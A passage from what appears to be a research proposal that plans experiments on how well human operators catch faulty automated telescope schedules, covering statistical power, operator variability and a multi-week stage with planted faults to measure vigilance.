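In the second and third cases, d′ and the cost of the approved schedules would show whether the change was worthwhile.

Finding enough operators would be difficult. With 24 operators, as many as the Army study had, each display would yield 240 decisions about bad schedules. If operators accepted 50 per cent of the bad schedules with one display and 30 per cent with another, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 9 points. With eight operators, it would be about 15 points. These figures treat the decisions as independent, which is not quite right because one operator may be careful throughout and one fault may be obvious to everybody. The analysis therefore has to allow for differences between operators and between schedules.

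Even a clear result might not hold in everyday work, because people who know that a quarter of the schedules are bad will look hard for faults. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI systems, cites a warning that people may become less able to detect failures as automation takes on more. A second stage should therefore run for several weeks of realistic shifts, with a fault planted in about one of every 100 schedules. The operators would know that some faults were planted but not when to expect them, and software would stop any bad schedule before a telescope acted on it.

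If 24 operators each reviewed 20 schedules a shift for 20 shifts, they would see 9,600 schedules and 96 planted faults. Each of two displays would get 48 faults, enough to detect only a large difference between them, of roughly 20 percentage points. But the study would also show whether operators still opened the forecasts in the fourth week, and whether they caught fewer faults then than in the first.
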